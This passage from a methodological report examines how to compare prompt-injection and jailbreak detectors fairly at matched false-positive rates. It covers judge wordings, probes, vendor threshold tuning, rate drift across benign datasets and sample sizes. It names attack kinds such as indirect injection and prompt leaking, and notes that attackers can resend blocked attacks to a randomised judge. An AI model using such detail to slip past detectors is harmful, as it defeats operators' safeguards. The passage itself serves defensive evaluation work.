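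The probe has a higher detection rate and a lower false-positive rate (FPR) than the judge given worked examples, so that pair needs no matching. For the judge's other wordings, the evaluator would have to move the probe's threshold to match their FPRs. The probe may not keep its lead at low FPRs. On the larger benign collection, it caught 20.5% of indirect injections at an FPR of 0.4%, slightly fewer than the 23.5% that the second wording catches at 0.5% here. The benign prompts differ, so this isn't a proper match, but it is a reason to run one before claiming that the probe beats the judge at every FPR.

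The security-analyst wording has the highest TPR, but its FPR of 18.9% is an average over very different inputs. It flagged 40.6% of the ordinary instructions in OpenOrca, and Fomin also reports that it flagged 91.1% of benign BIPIA emails. A probe matched to the same overall FPR could have quite different rates on each type of input.

Fomin dropped a fifth wording, which asked the model to reason step by step, because the model's answers to adversarial inputs always broke off before the verdict. An evaluator has to decide before the test whether an answer without a readable verdict counts as a flag. Counting it as a flag would have given this judge a TPR of 100% on those inputs, and its FPR would have depended on how often its answers to benign prompts also broke off.

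### Mixing two wordings at random

An evaluator can reach a rate between two fixed operating points by choosing between them at random for each input. If half the inputs go to the wording that names indirect injection and half to the one with worked examples, the expected FPR is (0.5% + 3.5%) / 2 = 2.0% and the expected TPR is (23.5% + 46.0%) / 2, or about 34.8%. If a share w of the inputs goes to the second wording, the general formulas are

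FPR = (1 − w) × FPR₁ + w × FPR₂

TPR = (1 − w) × TPR₁ + w × TPR₂

With w = 0.3, the mixture has the same 1.4% FPR as the standard wording but catches about 30% of the injections instead of 11%. There is therefore no reason to use the standard wording at that FPR.

Mixing also lets the evaluator compare the judge with the probe at equal TPR. To catch 68.2% of the injections, the judge would have to use the security-analyst wording for about 47% of inputs and the worked examples for the rest. The mixture's FPR would be about 10.8%, compared with 3.4% for the probe.

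The formulas give the mixture's expected rates, so the evaluator doesn't need to run it. A judge that returned a proper score might do better, so the mixture's performance is a lower limit on what the model could achieve.

Random mixing has a further problem in real deployments, because an attacker can resend an attack that was blocked. If only one of the two wordings catches the attack, a fifty-fifty mixture lets it through half the time. The operator can avoid this by flagging an input when at least two of the four wordings flag it, and can use the number of wordings that flag it as a coarse score. But the operator then pays for four calls per input, and the evaluator needs each wording's verdict on each prompt, because overall rates don't show how often the wordings agree.

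### Reading a score from the judge's token probabilities

Before a language model writes a word, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can turn a judge into a scoring detector:

score = P(UNSAFE) / (P(UNSAFE) + P(SAFE))

Suppose the model gives SAFE a probability of 0.60 and UNSAFE 0.30. Taking the more likely word gives SAFE, but the score is 0.33, so a threshold of 0.3 would flag the input. Always taking the more likely word is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

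Fomin saved only the judge's text, but anyone who runs an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B can also save its output probabilities, as Weng and colleagues did with their image filters.

The method works only if the verdict comes at the start of the answer. If the model reasons first, the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning it happened to write and is often very close to 0 or 1. The evaluator must also check how the model splits the two answers into tokens. UNSAFE may take several tokens, and the model may spread its probability over variants such as "unsafe" and "Unsafe". Asking for a single letter, such as A or B, makes the score easier to compute.

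Some commercial interfaces return no token probabilities, or return them only for the few most likely tokens. When the judge is confident that a prompt is safe, UNSAFE can be missing from that short list, so many benign prompts get a score of exactly 0. If the interface returns no probabilities, the evaluator can run the judge 20 times with random sampling and use the share of UNSAFE answers as the score. This gives 21 possible scores but costs 20 times as much. Asking the judge for a number from 0 to 100 is cheaper, but models tend to choose round numbers, so many inputs end up tied.

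### Matching to figures in other papers

Evaluators often can't run a competing detector at all. Palit and Woods identified nine proprietary security tools but tested only three, largely because vendors didn't take part. When evaluators can't run a detector, they can only match its published FPR.

In a preprint, Goehausen and Sousa set out a protocol for comparing competitors' published results with Gate, a detector that their employer, Constellation Network, sells. If a competitor has published both a main metric and an FPR on a dataset, they set Gate's threshold to give the same FPR on that dataset and compare the main metric. That metric is F1 on mixed datasets, recall on attack-only datasets and one minus the FPR on benign-only datasets. If the competitor has no published FPR, they may set Gate's FPR to 1% instead.

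Their results for three datasets are below, with Gate's F1 at its global threshold for comparison. Vigil is the tool from Palit and Woods's test, Sharanga7 is a fine-tuned classifier from the security company Javelin, and ILION is a detector for AI agents, and its developer published figures on the ILION-Bench dataset.

| Dataset | Competitor | Published FPR | Competitor's F1 | Gate's F1, global threshold | Gate's F1, matched |
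|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | Vigil | 1.2% | 61.5% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| deepset | Lakera Guard | 0.7% | 82.3% | 90.8% | 88.7% |
| BIPIA | Sharanga7 | 0.0% | 88.0% | 80.2% | 91.9% |
| ILION-Bench | ILION | 7.9% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| ILION-Bench | Lakera Guard | 29.5% | 80.9% | 74.6% | 83.9% |

The deepset figures for Vigil and Lakera Guard agree with Palit and Woods's results. When two detectors have equal FPRs on the same prompts, F1 ranks them in the same order as TPR, so using F1 doesn't invalidate these matches. But F1 understates the difference in TPR here. On deepset, an F1 of 88.7% at three false alarms corresponds to a TPR of about 81%, so Gate's lead over Lakera Guard is about 10 points in TPR but only 6.4 in F1.

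On ILION-Bench, raising Gate's FPR from 7.9% to 29.5% hardly changes its F1, because the extra false alarms nearly cancel out the extra attacks caught. If half the prompts were attacks, Gate's TPR would have risen by about 16 points. Few operators would accept the 29.5% FPR at which Gate is matched with Lakera Guard. Gate is ahead at that rate, but this doesn't help an operator whose limit is 1%.

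### What happens when only one vendor re-tunes

Gate beats Sharanga7 on BIPIA only after re-tuning. The dataset in *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) has 67 attacks and 58 benign prompts, and Goehausen and Sousa's version has the same total. At the global threshold, Gate's FPR is 0.0%, equal to the published figure for Sharanga7, but its F1 is 7.8 points lower. After re-tuning, Gate's F1 is 3.9 points higher and its FPR is still 0.0%.

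Any threshold above the highest benign score gives an FPR of 0.0%, and Goehausen and Sousa report one that catches about 57 of the 67 attacks. The gain comes from choosing a threshold specifically for BIPIA. Sharanga7 is a fine-tuned classifier whose threshold wasn't chosen this way, though its developers could presumably also have lowered it to just above the highest benign score. Its published F1 implies that it catches about 53 attacks, four fewer than Gate.

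Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026) calls per-dataset threshold tuning the most common shortcut in published evaluations and argues that it describes a detector that knows the test data in advance. Gate's headline results avoid this shortcut by using one global threshold, but the matched results use per-dataset tuning for only one side of the comparison.

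Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that choosing the matched thresholds on the same prompts they use for scoring slightly overstates Gate's F1. On deepset, the bias is probably small compared with the 10-point TPR gap. On BIPIA, where the re-tuned threshold only has to exceed 58 benign scores, the bias could account for much of Gate's lead.

### How the choice of competitor affects the result

Goehausen and Sousa's main table compares Gate with the best competitor on each dataset. For some datasets, they add a second line with Gate re-tuned to match a competitor's published false-positive rate (FPR). They use the highest-scoring competitor whose published FPR raises Gate's score when Gate is re-tuned to it, excluding Lakera Guard because it has a separate column. If re-tuning to every published FPR would lower Gate's score, they omit the line. Only three of the 15 datasets have this line, and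 readers can't tell which of the others lack it because no FPR was available and which because re-tuning would have lowered Gate's score.

On deepset, this rule selects Vigil, which Gate leads by 30.2 points. The ChatGPT judge and Rebuff both have published FPRs and higher F1 scores than Vigil in Palit and Woods's results, but the rule excludes them because matching their FPRs would lower Gate's F1 below the 90.8% it reaches at the global threshold. At Rebuff's FPR of 28.8%, Gate would raise about 115 false alarms, so its F1 would be at most 82.1% even if it caught every attack. At the judge's FPR of 43.1%, the limit is 75.4%.

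Gate would have beaten Rebuff. At an FPR of 1.2%, it catches about 86% of the deepset attacks, more than Rebuff catches at an FPR of 28.8%. This win doesn't count under the rule because F1 falls when false alarms increase faster than caught attacks. Comparing TPRs would avoid this problem, since a looser threshold can never lower the TPR.

One could reasonably leave out matches at an FPR of 43%, where the result has no practical use. A fixed limit, such as excluding competitors with an FPR above 5%, would do that without depending on Gate's score. Under the current rule, a matched line can never show Gate scoring lower than it does at its global threshold, though it can show Gate scoring below the competitor, as on ILION-Bench.

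### Frozen figures and missing rates

The competitors' figures come from different papers and years. Palit and Woods chose their tools in August 2024 and list Lakera Guard as updated daily. Goehausen and Sousa dated their preprint May 2026. Gate's lead on deepset is therefore over an old version of Lakera Guard, and the current version may be better or worse.

The benign prompts aren't always the same either. The figures for ILION and Lakera Guard on ILION-Bench come from 380 prompts, while Gate's come from 400. ILION's developer measured both ILION and Lakera Guard, so Lakera Guard's result comes from a competitor. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge this source's vendor bias.

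The comparison of Gate with Lakera Guard covers seven datasets, but the two detectors' false-positive rates (FPRs) are truly matched only on deepset and ILION-Bench. Two other datasets contain only benign inputs. The remaining three are parts of GenTel-Bench, a collection of jailbreaks, goal hijacking (attacks that replace the application's task) and prompt leaking (attacks that extract its hidden instructions). Lakera Guard has no published FPR on these three, so Gate runs at the stand-in FPR of 1%.

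The original results in *GenTel-Safe* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) include Lakera's accuracy, precision and recall on each part, so the missing rates can be calculated as they were earlier for Protect AI's detector. For jailbreaks, accuracy of 87.20%, precision of 92.12% and recall of 82.14% imply an attack share of 0.514 and an FPR of 7.4%. The last column below estimates Gate's TPR from its F1, assuming that about half of its prompts are attacks too.

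| Part of GenTel-Bench | Lakera's implied FPR | Lakera's TPR | Gate's FPR | Gate's TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7.4% | 82.1% | 1.0% | about 98% |
| Goal hijacking | 7.4% | 57.0% | 1.0% | about 100% |
| Prompt leaking | 7.3% | 99.4% | 1.0% | about 100% |

The stand-in put Gate at a disadvantage. Gate has the lower FPR and the higher TPR on all three parts, so its lead doesn't depend on matching the FPRs. However, its training data included other prompts from the same source. Goehausen and Sousa could have made a stronger case by deriving the missing FPRs.

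In other cases, using a stand-in FPR could give one detector an unfair advantage. Lakera Guard's published FPRs in this comparison range from 0.7% on deepset to 29.5% on ILION-Bench, so no single rate can represent it. If a competitor's true FPR were 0.1%, setting Gate to 1% would allow Gate ten times as many false alarms as the competitor.

When the published figures don't determine the competitor's FPR, the evaluator can find the lowest FPR at which the scoring detector matches the competitor's TPR. Suppose the competitor has a published TPR of 80% and the scoring detector reaches 80% at an FPR of 0.3%. The competitor is then better at that TPR only if its FPR is below 0.3%. Readers can judge how likely that is, but they couldn't check a comparison that simply assumed an FPR of 1%.

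### Benign-only datasets

Detectors can be compared only by their FPRs on a dataset without attacks, so matching those FPRs leaves nothing to compare. Goehausen and Sousa therefore show Gate at its global threshold on NotInject and on the benign part of WildGuard, and exclude these rows from their count of matched wins. Gate flags far fewer prompts than Lakera Guard on both datasets.

The differences show only that Gate's threshold was stricter for these prompts. A program that flagged nothing would score 100% on both datasets. One scanner from the LangKit library came close to that in Palit and Woods's test, flagging 0.2% of deepset's benign prompts and only 2.2% of the attacks. Llama Guard 3 leads on NotInject in Goehausen and Sousa's table, leaving 99.7% of the prompts unflagged, but it caught just 27.4% of indirect injections in Fomin's tests.

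To rank detectors with NotInject, which *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced, an evaluator has to add attacks from another dataset. The evaluator could loosen Gate's threshold until it flags 12.4% of NotInject, as Lakera Guard does, and then compare how many attacks each detector catches at those settings. Lakera Guard's TPR must come from the same version and configuration as its FPR, so the evaluator would probably need to run the service again.

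### A fairer version of the protocol

Goehausen and Sousa take more care than most vendors. They report a global threshold beside the matched ones, mark stand-in rates and self-reported scores, and treat the self-reported scores as upper bounds. Their table includes datasets on which Gate does badly, such as BIPIA, where it ranks seventh of 16 at the global threshold. They don't claim a win if the competitor's score falls inside Gate's confidence interval.

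That last safeguard doesn't always test the matched result. On ILION-Bench, Gate's reported F1 is 84.5%, with an interval from 83.7% to 85.5%, which includes ILION's 85.2%. But Gate's F1 is 83.6% when matched to ILION and 83.9% when matched to Lakera Guard, and its reported F1 is the same 84.5% for every competitor, whatever the competitor's FPR. The interval is therefore for a different threshold from either match.

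A fairer protocol would start by rerunning the competing detectors wherever possible. Goehausen and Sousa decline to do this because test splits, dataset versions and preprocessing differ between papers, but those differences are a good reason to run every detector on the same prompts. Vigil and LLM Guard are open source, and Palit and Woods were able to test Lakera Guard and Azure Prompt Shields.

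The evaluator would then use the same rule to set thresholds for all the scoring detectors, including Gate and classifiers like Sharanga7. For a service that can't be adjusted, they would measure its FPR on one half of the benign prompts, set Gate's threshold to match that rate on the same half, and report both detectors' TPRs and their FPRs on the other half. If the service raised no false alarms on the first half, Gate would keep its global threshold, provided that threshold also raised none there.

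Evaluators would have to choose the competitors and the highest FPR worth matching before anyone saw Gate's scores. The table would then include every competitor that met the conditions, even those for which matching made Gate look worse.

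## Whether equal rates on one dataset stay equal on another

A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on calibration prompts keeps that rate only on benign inputs that score similarly. On other benign inputs, the rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and it can rise for one detector while falling for another.

Two detectors with equal false-positive rates on one dataset can have different rates on another. Suppose one detector gives high scores to commands and another gives high scores to unusual text, and an evaluator sets both to a 1% false-positive rate on a collection of quiz questions. Quiz questions contain few commands and little unusual text, so both thresholds end up low. Office email is full of requests such as "forward this to Anna and delete the old version", so the first detector might flag 8% of it and the second 1%. On pasted computer code, the rates might be reversed.

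### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much the rates change between datasets for the jailbreak detectors they tested. They set each threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to benign prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot use. The table also gives the TPRs at the thresholds they normally used, set for a 5% FPR on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. The chat model is Llama-2, and the TPRs are averages over the twelve jailbreak families.

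| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | TPR, Dolly threshold | TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |

With the Dolly thresholds, all five detectors have a nominal FPR of 5%, and the linear probe catches 18 percentage points more attacks than GradSafe. But the probe also raises two and a half times as many false alarms as GradSafe on real users' prompts. With the ToxicChat thresholds, the two have realised FPRs of 4.0% and 4.4%, and the probe's lead shrinks to less than one point. MTK is narrowly ahead of the probe with the Dolly thresholds but 13.5 points behind it with the ToxicChat ones, even though MTK's realised FPR is slightly higher.

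The drift also depends on the chat model. MTK's FPR on ToxicChat with the Dolly threshold ranges from 11.6% on Llama-3 to 27.2% on Mistral. On Mistral, GradSafe flags 30.4% of the ToxicChat prompts and HiddenDetect flags 2.6%, even though their thresholds were set for the same target FPR on Dolly. Of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model, only HiddenDetect on Mistral had a Dolly threshold that was too strict. Setting its threshold on ToxicChat instead raised its TPR from 3.7% to 9.4%.

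A threshold based on only 200 prompts would miss its target somewhat by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone should rarely push the realised FPR above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 rates on ToxicChat are higher than that. When they reset MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one, MTK still raised fewer false alarms than it did with the Dolly threshold. They ran this control only for MTK, but it shows that the kind of prompt caused MTK's excess, rather than the number of prompts. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak wording made little difference, so the false alarms were not mostly mislabelled attacks.

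MTK and the probe drifted partly because both had Dolly prompts among their benign reference examples. The calibration prompts were different prompts from the same collection, so they got unusually low scores, which lowered the threshold. The perplexity filter has no reference examples, so its drift must have another cause. Real users' prompts probably contain more typing errors, pasted text and odd formatting than curated ones, which makes them less predictable.

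A detector trained on the calibration source can gain an unfair advantage. Fomin's results suggest how large this advantage can be. At a threshold of 0.5, the activation probe flagged 17.4% of Enron emails when it had trained on none, but only 0.8% of a separate set of Enron emails when it had trained on others from that collection. If an evaluator calibrated the Enron-trained probe on Enron emails, its threshold would be too low for any other company's mail, which would inflate its TPR. The calibration prompts should therefore come from a source that none of the detectors trained on, although publishers don't always disclose their training data.

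### Detectors that swap places between sources

*Confidently Wrong* set its fixed 1% thresholds on the 399 benign prompts of the deepset dataset. Besides the three classifiers, the paper tested a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B, scored by its token probabilities. The table shows the share of benign inputs each detector flagged.

| Benign source | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Judge |
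|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (calibration) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| BIPIA emails and tables | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Jailbreak dataset, benign part | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| NotInject | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

Protect AI's detector raises by far the most false alarms on BIPIA and the fewest on the jailbreak dataset. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 raises the most on the jailbreak dataset and, of the three new sources, the fewest on BIPIA. No single correction, such as making one detector's threshold stricter, would equalise their rates on both sources.

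The cause may be the low thresholds, which are 0.028 for Protect AI's detector and 0.004 and 0.021 for the two versions of Prompt Guard 2. Nearly all of deepset's benign prompts score so close to zero that a threshold of 0.004 keeps the FPR at 1%. At that threshold, a harmless document that scores 0.01 would count as an attack.

The detection rates on the new sources are therefore not comparable. On the jailbreak dataset, the larger Prompt Guard 2 catches 99.0% of attacks and Protect AI's detector catches 86.4%, but Prompt Guard 2 has about 13 times the FPR. On BIPIA, the judge catches only 19.5% of the injections that change the form of the answer, for example by asking for it in code or in another language. But its AUROC on them is 0.909 and its FPR is 0.1%, so a looser threshold could probably catch many more of them within a 1% FPR budget.

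A stricter FPR limit doesn't prevent the rate from drifting between datasets. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) describe a detector that runs each input through a vision-language model and compares its activations with those of stored examples. The score is the share of malicious examples among the nearest ones, averaged over several layers. They chose each threshold to keep the FPR on validation data at or below 0.1%. For text, the benign validation data were 14,042 exam questions and 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The benign test data were 600 prompts, split equally among yes-or-no questions, Dolly instructions and hotel reviews.

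With Gemma-3 as the underlying model, SALLIE flagged 36 of the 600 benign texts, an FPR of 6.0%, or 60 times the 0.1% limit. It flagged 11% of the Dolly instructions, 7% of the yes-or-no questions and none of the hotel reviews. With Phi-3.5, it flagged 3 of the 600, or 0.5%. The order reversed on 460 benign images, where SALLIE flagged none with Gemma-3 and 49 with Phi-3.5, an FPR of 10.7%.

Azov and colleagues chose among many settings using the validation data, so some overshoot was likely. But the overshoot also occurred with Gemma-4, whose FPR on the text prompts was 2.3%, even though they had kept that model out of the search for settings and adjusted only its threshold.

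Azov and colleagues applied the same 0.1% validation limit to several rival detectors. On the benign text prompts, HiddenDetect then had an FPR of 2%, a perplexity filter 33%, EEG-Defender 77% and PIShield 100%. The last two, like SALLIE, read a model's activations. PIShield and SALLIE with Phi-3.5 had the same validation limit and similar F1 scores on text (0.75 and 0.79), but PIShield flagged every benign prompt and SALLIE flagged one in 200. Azov and colleagues rebuilt some of the rival detectors themselves, so the results may not reflect the originals.

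Fomin's best thresholds for the probe are weaker evidence. They range from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav, and using 0.5 instead lowers F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 on deepset, but by less than 1 on jayavibhav. The best thresholds maximise F1, so they also depend on each dataset's share of attacks, which is 95% on BIPIA. That share can't explain the whole range, because deepset has a smaller share of attacks than jayavibhav but a far lower best threshold. Fomin also trained a new probe for each dataset, so some of the variation comes from the probes.

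### Equal pooled rates, different rates on every source

Combining several benign sources into one calibration set doesn't ensure that detectors' false-positive rates (FPRs) stay equal on another dataset, because detectors with the same pooled FPR can have different rates on individual sources. For example, two detectors could each raise 80 false alarms on 4,000 benign inputs, with those alarms distributed differently across the sources.

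| Benign source | Inputs | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 2,000 | 10 (0.5%) | 50 (2.5%) |
| Office emails | 1,000 | 60 (6.0%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Programming questions | 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) | 25 (2.5%) |
| All | 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) | 80 (2.0%) |

The pooled rate is a weighted average of the rates on the individual sources:

pooled FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + w₃ × FPR₃

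Each w is the share of inputs from that source. The two detectors have equal pooled rates only for certain weights, such as the 50%, 25% and 25% in the table. On an email assistant whose inputs are 90% emails and 10% chat messages, A would have an FPR of about 5.5% and B about 0.7%. On a chatbot that receives only chat messages, A would have an FPR of 0.5% and B 2.5%.

Fomin's results include a milder, real case. Besides the main probe, Fomin trained a small neural network on the same activations and a logistic regression on sparse features, which re-encode the activations so that only a few numbers are above zero at a time. The FPRs below are for a threshold of 0.5, and each classifier was tested on a source left out of its training data.

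| Benign source | Main probe | Sparse features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 17.4% | 14.3% | 18.9% |
| 10k_prompts (varied requests) | 7.6% | 10.9% | 7.6% |
| SoftAge (prompt-engineering examples) | 4.9% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| OpenOrca instructions | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Dolly instructions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| All, pooled | 6.8% | 6.7% | 6.9% |

The pooled rates are almost the same without any adjustment, but the classifier with sparse features flags fewer emails and more of the varied requests than the main probe does. Each classifier's FPR on Enron is more than 40 times its FPR on Dolly. One likely reason is that after Fomin removed Enron from the training data, it contained many emails with injections and few harmless ones.

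Fomin's sampling determines how much each source counts toward the pooled FPR. Fomin took up to 10,000 prompts from each source, so emails make up about a quarter of the benign prompts. If emails made up 80% and the other sources kept their relative proportions, the pooled FPR would be 14.6% for the main probe and 12.3% for the classifier with sparse features.

### Hard benign prompts

False-positive rates often drift most on hard benign prompts. In NotInject, the best-known set of these, a language model wrote the prompts around trigger words such as "ignore" or "cancel". At the thresholds from *Confidently Wrong*, Protect AI's detector flags 46.0% of them, compared with 1.0% of deepset's benign prompts. Lowering that rate to 1% would require a far stricter threshold, and the detector would then miss more attacks on every dataset.

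For some detectors, no threshold combines a high F1 with a low FPR on harmless prompts about security-related topics. *PIDS-Bench* took such prompts from public text collections, trained each of its two neural detectors five times, and tried every threshold for every version. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on these prompts. With an F1 of at least 0.95, the lowest FPRs averaged 22.6% for the fine-tuned DeBERTa model and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and the lowest for a simpler word-counting detector was 24.1%.

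*PIDS-Bench* also found that the DeBERTa model's threshold, tuned on validation data, ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five training runs. A threshold set for one version of a detector may therefore be useless for the next, even if only the random seed changes.

Training on hard benign prompts seems to reduce false positives sharply, but the gain may not carry over to prompts from other sources. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, trained a word-based detector on LLMail and BIPIA. It flagged 65.2% of the benign prompts in NotInject. After they added NotInject examples to the training data, the rate fell to 0.6%, while F1 on BIPIA dropped only from 0.770 to 0.730. *PIDS-Bench* tested the same remedy with its own hard benign prompts. This nearly eliminated false positives on prompts written or selected for the benchmark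 in the same style, but most false positives on prompts from public collections remained, even with more training examples.

If a detector was trained on NotInject, a low FPR there is weak evidence of a low FPR on other data, and setting its threshold on NotInject is a bigger problem. Hashmi and colleagues used NotInject to train their full system and set its strict threshold on NotInject examples held out for validation. The training probably lowers the system's scores on these prompts, so a loose threshold is enough to reach the target rate. A detector not trained on NotInject would need a much stricter threshold to reach the same rate, and that alone would make it catch fewer attacks on every other dataset.

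Even for detectors that didn't train on it, NotInject is a poor dataset for matching false-positive rates for general use, because it is unlike everyday traffic and doesn't cover every kind of difficult harmless input. According to *PIDS-Bench*, the NotInject paper warns that the dataset may understate false positives on realistic prompts from varied fields. In *PIDS-Bench*'s tests, the word-counting detector flagged 25.2% of benign legal text, which has little to do with trigger words such as "ignore". Evaluators should set thresholds on more ordinary inputs and report the FPR on hard benign prompts separately.

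### Four remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to calibrate on traffic like the intended application's. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, setting MTK's threshold on ToxicChat brought its FPR on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, depending on the chat model. TPR also fell sharply, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2, but the higher figure had come with an FPR of nearly 24% on such prompts, so the drop is not a loss of real performance. If evaluators lack access to live traffic, a public collection of real prompts is the next best choice. Thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat transferred better from one to the other than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not perfectly.

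Live traffic is private, changes over time and contains some attacks. If attacks go unnoticed among the calibration inputs, more of the better detector's highest scores will belong to attacks, so it will get a stricter threshold, as it does when detectors are matched by the share of inputs they flag. Someone therefore has to check the highest-scoring inputs by hand, which for most false-positive budgets means reading hundreds of inputs rather than thousands.

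Reporting the realised FPR for each benign source takes little extra work, since the evaluator already has the scores. An operator can then multiply each rate by that source's share of their own traffic and add the results, as in the email assistant example. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely each public source resembles the corresponding traffic. Reporting unequal rates also does not equalise them, so the TPRs reported alongside them may still not be comparable.

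For a fair comparison, the evaluator can match the detectors' false-positive rates (FPRs) on each source separately. The evaluator should pair each kind of attack with benign inputs that arrive by the same route, such as injected emails with harmless emails. Suppose detectors A and B from the invented example catch 82% and 74% of injections in emails at the thresholds that gave equal pooled FPRs. At those thresholds, A also flags 6.0% of harmless emails, while B flags 0.5%. If the evaluator raises A's threshold until it flags only 0.5% of harmless emails, A might catch only 60% of the injections, and B would then be the better detector for an email assistant.

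Matching false-positive rates separately for each source produces a ranking of detectors for each one, and these rankings may differ. It also requires enough benign inputs of every kind, and attack-only datasets often have no natural benign counterpart. LLMail can be paired with Enron, but the two differ in much more than the presence of an injection. An operator can use the separate thresholds only if the application records where each input came from. An email assistant can usually distinguish a retrieved message from a user's request, but a company that screens many customers' traffic may receive both in the same form.

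If the operator needs a single threshold and can't predict the mix of inputs, the evaluator can match the detectors on the sources where each has its highest false-positive rate. With a limit of 2%, the evaluator would raise A's threshold until A flagged at most 2% of emails, and B's until B flagged at most 2% of chat messages and at most 2% of programming questions. Neither detector would then exceed 2% on any mixture of these three sources, because a weighted average can't be higher than its largest component.

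With this protection, A's stricter threshold would also apply to chat messages, where its FPR was already only 0.5%, so A would needlessly miss more attacks there, and the pooled rates would no longer be equal. A single unusual source can also decide the whole comparison. In Fomin's collection, Enron would do so for all three classifiers, which makes sense for a detector that will screen email but not for one that will screen only quiz questions. If the evaluator added NotInject to the sources in *Confidently Wrong*, NotInject would set the threshold for Protect AI's detector, while the jailbreak dataset would still set the thresholds for the smaller Prompt Guard 2 and the judge. The evaluator should therefore decide which sources count before seeing the scores and include only those that the application is likely to receive.

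## How many prompts a comparison needs

When an evaluator matches two detectors at a 1% FPR, the match can depend on just a few false alarms. On NotInject's 339 prompts, 1% is about three false alarms, and a similar sample could easily have produced one or six. The evaluator therefore needs to know how far the measured rates could be from the true ones, and whether chance could explain a lead in TPR.

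### Measuring a low false-positive rate

Suppose a detector whose threshold was set on other data flags 3 of the 339 prompts, or 0.88%. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For a measured rate r on n prompts, the Wilson interval is

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. Here it runs from 0.3% to 2.6%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities and is slightly cautious, runs from 0.2% to 2.6%. Two detectors with three false alarms each could therefore have true FPRs that differ several times over.

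The textbook formula, r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), gives −0.1% to 1.9%, which includes impossible negative rates and has too low an upper limit. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in a simulation with 100 questions. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations.

If a detector raises no false alarms, the textbook interval shrinks to a single point at zero, so the rule of three is a better guide. A detector with a true FPR of p has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of raising no false alarms on n benign prompts, and this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero false alarms on NotInject is therefore consistent with an FPR of up to 0.9%. Azure Prompt Shields flagged none of deepset's 399 benign prompts, so its true FPR could be as high as 0.75%, about the rate measured for Lakera Guard. On the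 58 benign prompts in the small version of BIPIA, where Gate and Sharanga7 both have an FPR of 0.0%, the limit is about 5%. Showing that an FPR is very low takes far more data. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports no false positives in 10,000 trials of its hardened systems, which gives a Wilson upper limit of 0.0384% on their FPR.

To measure an FPR of p to within a margin d, an evaluator needs roughly

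n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

benign prompts.

| True FPR | Prompts to measure it within half its value | Prompts to measure it within a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 290 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 15,400 | 96,000 |

Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.5 percentage points takes about 1,500 prompts, and measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 points takes about 15,400. Both produce about 15 false alarms, and the relative precision depends almost entirely on that number. Every row of the right-hand column requires more than 90 false alarms.

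Fewer attacks are needed because TPRs are rarely so close to zero. About 320 are enough to measure a TPR of 70% to within five points. But averages over attack families can hide very small samples. Tehabsim and colleagues had only 19 prompts from one family of persuasive paraphrases, and MTK caught 14 of them on Llama-2. The Wilson interval for that TPR runs from 51% to 88%. The twelve families count equally in the average, so each of these 19 prompts moves it by 0.44 points, while each of the 500 SAA prompts moves it by less than 0.02.

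All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent. If a dataset contains groups of m similar prompts, such as one request in m wordings, its effective size is about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how alike a detector's results are within a group, from 0 to 1. With groups of ten and ρ = 0.5, 500 prompts carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that supervise language models, allowed for such groups in its jailbreak data. Two of the ten differences between leading systems that had looked significant then no longer did.

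### The threshold's own sampling error

The calibration set is also a sample. If it happens to contain few high-scoring prompts, the evaluator sets the threshold too low, and the true FPR exceeds the budget even on the same kind of traffic.

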